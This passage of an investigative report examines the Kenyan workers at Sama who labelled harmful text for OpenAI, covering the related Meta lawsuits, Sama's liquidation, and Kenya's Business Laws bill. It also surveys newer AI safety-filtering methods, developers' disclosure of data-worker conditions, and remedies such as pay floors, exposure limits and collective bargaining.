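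In September 2025, 35 technology workers, including content moderators and ride-hailing drivers, asked a court to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill. They argued that the Senate had failed to hold public hearings and had favoured technology companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*. They also said the majority leader had confirmed that companies were threatening to withdraw investment unless the bill passed. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on the technology industry in Africa, supported the case. Whatever the court decided, members approved the changes to the bill the following August. Otieno and colleagues were still calling it a bill that autumn, so it had probably not yet become law.

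### Who can be sued in Kenya?

The lawsuits against Meta are the best guide to whether a Kenyan court would hear a claim against OpenAI. Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Another 43 moderators began a case in March 2023, and it later grew to 185 claimants. They argued that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Meta replied that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*.

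Kenyan judges have repeatedly refused to let Meta out of these cases. A court declined to remove the company from Motaung's case in February 2023, and in April a judge ruled that the employment court could hear the moderators' claim of unfair dismissal. The Court of Appeal later dismissed Meta's appeal. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* dates that decision to the weeks before April 2026, but Otieno and colleagues place a ruling against Meta on the same question in September 2024. These are probably the same decision, and the earlier date is more likely to be right. The rulings establish that Kenyan courts can hear the claims, but they don't settle whether Meta owes the moderators anything.

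The High Court went further in a case that does not involve employment. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan constitutional rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. Meta argued that the dispute belonged in an American court. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the court ruled it could hear the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed it. Sama ran that centre, so the court accepted an outsourced office as a sufficient connection between Kenya and an American company.

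These rulings would help an OpenAI labeller, but OpenAI's connection with Kenya was weaker than Meta's. Its work at Sama ended within months, so a claimant could not show a continuing operation. OpenAI also appears to have had less control over the work. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* reported that Sama's staff on Meta's AI products worked in Meta's own software, and that Sama's only system was for tracking time. OpenAI said it did not set the labellers' targets. A labeller could argue more strongly that OpenAI created the danger, since it selected the text, than that OpenAI was in practice the employer.

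Workers also sought influence outside the courts. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT resolved to register a content moderators' union, with support from Kenya's communications workers' union. But a union normally bargains with the employer, which for the OpenAI teams was Sama. By then Sama had given up both moderation and the OpenAI work, so the former labellers had little left to negotiate.

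### Sama's collapse

Sama lost another large Meta contract, for content and data annotation, in April 2026. On 16 April, it gave redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts*. It followed the Employment Act's section on redundancies and said it would offer counselling and help with the transition. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that Sama intended to continue annotating data and evaluating AI models for other clients.

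Seven months later, on 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors.

This is weaker evidence that lawsuits destroy jobs than supporters of the Business Laws bill could claim. The claims did threaten Sama. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company in a recent suit. But Sama had also just lost a contract that supported more than a thousand jobs, and a company in that position could fail without being sued. Meta ended that contract while the bill was before Parliament, so the prospect of legal protection did not keep it in Nairobi. If the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024,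 Meta also kept using Sama for a year and a half after losing the argument about jurisdiction, which makes it less likely that the ruling drove Meta away.

The Oversight Lab responded that month with a statement on Meta's treatment of workers in Kenya. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Lab called for investigations of the companies involved and tighter regulation of outsourcing, both of which the labellers had requested in 2023. The Lab also called for compensation.

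It is now difficult for the OpenAI labellers to obtain compensation. Kenya's Employment Act generally gives workers three years to sue, and the petition did not pause this period because it was not a lawsuit. The project ended in March 2022, and most of the petitioners had left Sama by the end of that year, so their ordinary employment claims probably expired during 2025. A claim that Sama or OpenAI violated their constitutional rights has no fixed deadline, but a judge could dismiss it for unreasonable delay.

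A successful claim against Sama might also bring in very little. People with claims against a company in liquidation usually share whatever money is left, and the labellers would be competing with the Facebook moderators and Sama's other creditors. That leaves OpenAI as the only defendant with substantial money. The bill would protect OpenAI from future claims of this kind. Whether it would also cover work done in 2021 and 2022 depends on its final wording.

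The liquidation may also make evidence harder to obtain. Sama's files should include records of the counselling appointments, quotas and instructions that the company and its workers have disputed since 2023. A parliamentary investigation could have requested these records while Sama still had managers in Nairobi to explain them. Anyone who wants them now will probably have to ask the liquidator before they are dispersed or destroyed.

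## Does AI safety still depend on people reading harmful material, and on what terms?

AI developers still need people to read harmful material, but language models can now follow written rules to do much of the basic sorting that Sama's workers did. People write and test those rules. Developers publish too little about the human work for outsiders to tell how much of it remains.

### From labelled examples to written rules

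Anthropic published an early alternative to human labels, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. Its researchers gave a chatbot a short list of principles and a large set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The chatbot criticised its own answers against the principles and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. For a further round of training, a model rather than people picked the less harmful answer from each pair. People still judged which answers were more helpful, and had written many of the prompts. Written principles still play "a crucial role" in training Anthropic's chatbot, according to the company's *Claude's constitution* (2026).

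Constitutional AI changes how the chatbot itself answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how the company applied written rules to the separate job of detecting harmful text. Policy experts write the rules and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its choices, look for ambiguities in the rules and rewrite them. Once they are satisfied, GPT-4 can label text in bulk, and its labels can be used to train a smaller, cheaper filter.

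This would have helped the Sama labeller who asked how to classify a story in which consent seemed to change midway, because a disagreement over the story would have sent an expert back to the rules. Somebody would still have had to read it. GPT-4 matched lightly trained moderators, but well-trained ones outperformed it in every area tested, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*.

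In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter that takes a policy and a passage together and gives a verdict with its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a conventional filter infers the policy from labelled examples, so developers must retrain it whenever the policy changes. OpenAI based the new filter on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it had trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The announcement does not give the number of experts or how much they read.

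OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a filter had to label each passage correctly under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2 per cent of passages, and the better of the two public versions for 46.3 per cent. One wrong label was enough to fail a passage, so these figures do not mean that half of all harmful text gets through. OpenAI also found that filters trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples, roughly the number of passages it sent to Sama, could still do better, and it recommended them for more complex risks.

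Reading the rules each time is also slow and uses a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 per cent of OpenAI's total computing power. For subjects such as self-harm, the company therefore runs small conventional filters first and passes only the relevant text to Safety Reasoner. Successors to the 2022 filter are still in use and are still trained on labelled examples.

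### What the laboratories disclose

People also test finished models by trying to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic hires workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' published terms, found the same wording in Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic pioneered the replacement of human harm labels, but it still pays outside workers for safety work. Adversarial testers have to think up harmful requests and read the replies, which may be as disturbing as anything labellers read.

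Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) assesses how much developers reveal about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes a point for disclosing how data workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have. According to CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI disclosed none of this for o3 and o4-mini, nor did it disclose who supplied its human-made data or what instructions they received. Anthropic described the welfare standards it sets for suppliers but withheld their names as proprietary and gave no pay figures. Neither company earned the point, though a developer could have earned it by admitting that it did not know the workers' conditions.

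### Kenyan data work in 2025 and 2026

Better safety filters would not spare all data workers from disturbing material, because some label it for other AI products. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP that people training a system to write autopsy reports had to zoom in on and outline the wounds of the dead, without mental health support. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for a labelling company, then worked a second job impersonating AI companions in sexual chats. He described insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and eventually quit.

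Both men help lead the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi-based group that campaigns for better pay and conditions. After Meta ended its contract with Sama, the wage research organisation WageIndicator ran a survey with the association and published the results in *Life After Meta* (2026). In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or employer, and men 26,107. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and no women earned what WageIndicator estimates a self-employed data worker needs for living costs and expenses such as internet access. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting.

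Only 57 people completed the survey, all of them volunteers, at a time of mass redundancies. Their hours also varied, so the averages are rough. Even so, an agent on the OpenAI project four years earlier earned more in salary and bonus than the average respondent earned from their main job in 2026, before adjusting for inflation.

Fairwork found that in October 2025 Sama still gave nobody a permanent contract, not even people with several years' service. Between contracts, Sama could "bench" workers, leaving them without wages or benefits while they hoped to be rehired. Some workers said fear of being benched kept them from complaining and made them work longer hours. By that October, Sama had added work-related mental illness to its workplace injury policy, which might have helped the OpenAI labellers if it had come earlier.

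Other employers also face serious allegations. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) repeats media reports that managers at the outsourcing firm Teleperformance refused to let Olubunmi, a Nigerian employee in Kenya, take a trip home that her contract allowed. According to the same account, she had no work permit.

### The argument over safety labour

Critics accuse the AI industry of hiding the labour it depends on. Andrew Strait, an AI ethicist whom Perrigo quoted, wrote that systems like ChatGPT "are not magic" and rely on huge supply chains of human labour. The Partnership on AI, a coalition that included OpenAI, had suggested that companies might be hiding this dependence when they celebrated their technology's efficiency. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao compares the large AI companies to colonial empires that take labour and resources from poorer places and keep the profits.

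Thanking labellers, as OpenAI did in the 2022 paper on the filter, doesn't disclose their working conditions. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their suppliers confidential, but those reasons don't justify withholding a wage range or a limit on exposure.

Hao's charge that the poorest people bear the harm is harder to answer. The best reply is that a few dozen people read abusive text so that far more people, some of them children, would see less of it. ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week of its launch. Perrigo himself told CJR that OpenAI was right to build protections into the chatbot, and that the shame was how the outsourcing firm had handled the work.

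The benefit to users is a reason to have a filter, but it does not justify the terms on which people helped to build it, because it did not depend on saving money on their pay. Doubling an agent's take-home pay for every hour that the contracts could have covered would have cost about $21,000 before tax. In January 2023, OpenAI was in talks that would value it at $29 billion.

The WageIndicator figures support the claim that the project paid well by local standards. But the bonus was meant to compensate workers for explicit material, and they could judge whether it was enough only if they knew what they would be reading. The petitioners said their contracts had not made this clear. Cockerell (2025) reported in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* that another Nairobi worker, James Oyange, expected to do customer service in a call centre and ended up moderating violent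 and hateful posts.

The best evidence for the companies' defenders is that labellers objected to the cancellation because the work fed their families. Some wanted to continue even though they knew by then what the passages were like. This does not make the terms fair, since people can prefer a harmful job to a worse-paid one and still deserve better treatment in it. But it shows that critics can hurt the people they want to help if their campaigns only persuade a client to leave. Automation could hurt them too. Perrigo told CJR that it would be good news if GPT-4 could moderate as well as people, but that the former moderators would lose their jobs and gain nothing.

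### Who was responsible?

In January 2023, OpenAI said that Sama managed pay and counselling. Six months later, a spokesperson said that OpenAI established and shared its own "ethical and wellness standards" for annotators, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. If those standards existed in 2021, OpenAI had accepted some responsibility for conditions at Sama but did not enforce the standards well. If it wrote them later, it had realised that leaving welfare to the supplier was not enough.

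Critics of outsourcing answer that the client sets the price and chooses the content. The argument about content is convincing here, because OpenAI selected the passages and defined the categories, so it knew better than anyone what the labellers would read. The argument about price is weaker, because Sama could have paid higher wages out of the $12.50 an hour it received. Sama therefore bears most of the responsibility for the low pay and the counselling, while OpenAI shares responsibility for the labellers' exposure to the material. OpenAI also did not say that it had checked the safeguards it believed Sama had in place.

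Joan Kinyua, the association's president, also blames governments. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she described data workers who went unpaid for a month and had nobody to report it to. She accused governments in poorer countries of giving away educated labour without fighting for workers' rights. Kenya's president has promised a million jobs in computer-based services, which gives the government a reason to avoid scaring clients away, but a client can ask for payslips without waiting for Parliament to act.

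### What would the remedies have changed in 2021?

The Partnership on AI published guidance on buying data work in mid-2021, a few months before the Sama project began, and has since expanded it. The Partnership asks buyers to pay a living wage, run a pilot first, test their instructions and give workers a way to raise problems. A text pilot with confidential interviews could have shown within weeks how many passages people could read in a shift and how the reading affected them. But the guidance was voluntary, and to follow it OpenAI would have had to check Sama's claim that it already paid more than a living wage.

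Fairwork now offers such checks. Under its certification scheme, Fairwork asks client companies to write its standards into supplier contracts, and it reviews documents and interviews workers at the start. An early review of Sama would probably have found serious problems, since Fairwork's first assessment in 2023 did. Follow-up audits come one or two years later, so they would have been too late for a project that lasted five months.

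**Limits on exposure.** OpenAI received its labels in less than half the time its year-long contract allowed, so it had time for slower reading. Halving the hours each person spent on explicit text would have meant hiring more readers or taking longer. Hiring more readers would have spread the same total exposure over more people, which might still have been safer, judging by Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators. Sama would also have had to keep paying the full bonus so that workers didn't lose income by reading less explicit text.

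A pay floor in the contract is the remedy most likely to have raised wages in Nairobi, because OpenAI could have required one without changing what it paid Sama. Anthropic's minimum rate for data labellers shows that a client can set a floor. It would need to cover every hour worked, including counselling and meetings, or it would be easy to evade. Women in the WageIndicator survey did an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. OpenAI would also have needed to see payslips, which Perrigo later obtained without its help.

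If OpenAI had named Sama as its supplier in 2021, reporters and campaigners could have asked about conditions while the labelling was still going on. Publicity seems to have won Sama's Facebook moderators a pay rise, but it may also have led to the OpenAI labellers losing their project and their bonus. Disclosure would have protected the labellers better if the contract had also guaranteed notice and pay on cancellation.

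**Collective bargaining.** The Data Labelers Association, which did not exist in 2021, gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 1,100 by June 2026. Its demands include better mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Without such agreements, the OpenAI labellers would have found it easier to seek help outside Sama. But most members keep their membership secret because they fear repercussions from the platforms, Kanyugi said in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. This secrecy will make it hard for them to bargain through the association.

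Sama adopted a policy in favour of union rights after 2023, but by October 2025 it had not recognised any independent workers' body or moved towards a collective agreement. Workers told Fairwork that when they asked for higher pay, managers said they could quit. A few dozen labellers would have had little power on their own in 2021, since Sama gave up the whole OpenAI contract within months. An agreement covering all of Sama's Nairobi staff could have set quotas and guaranteed counselling during paid hours. It could have changed what OpenAI sent them to read only if OpenAI had also been a party to it.
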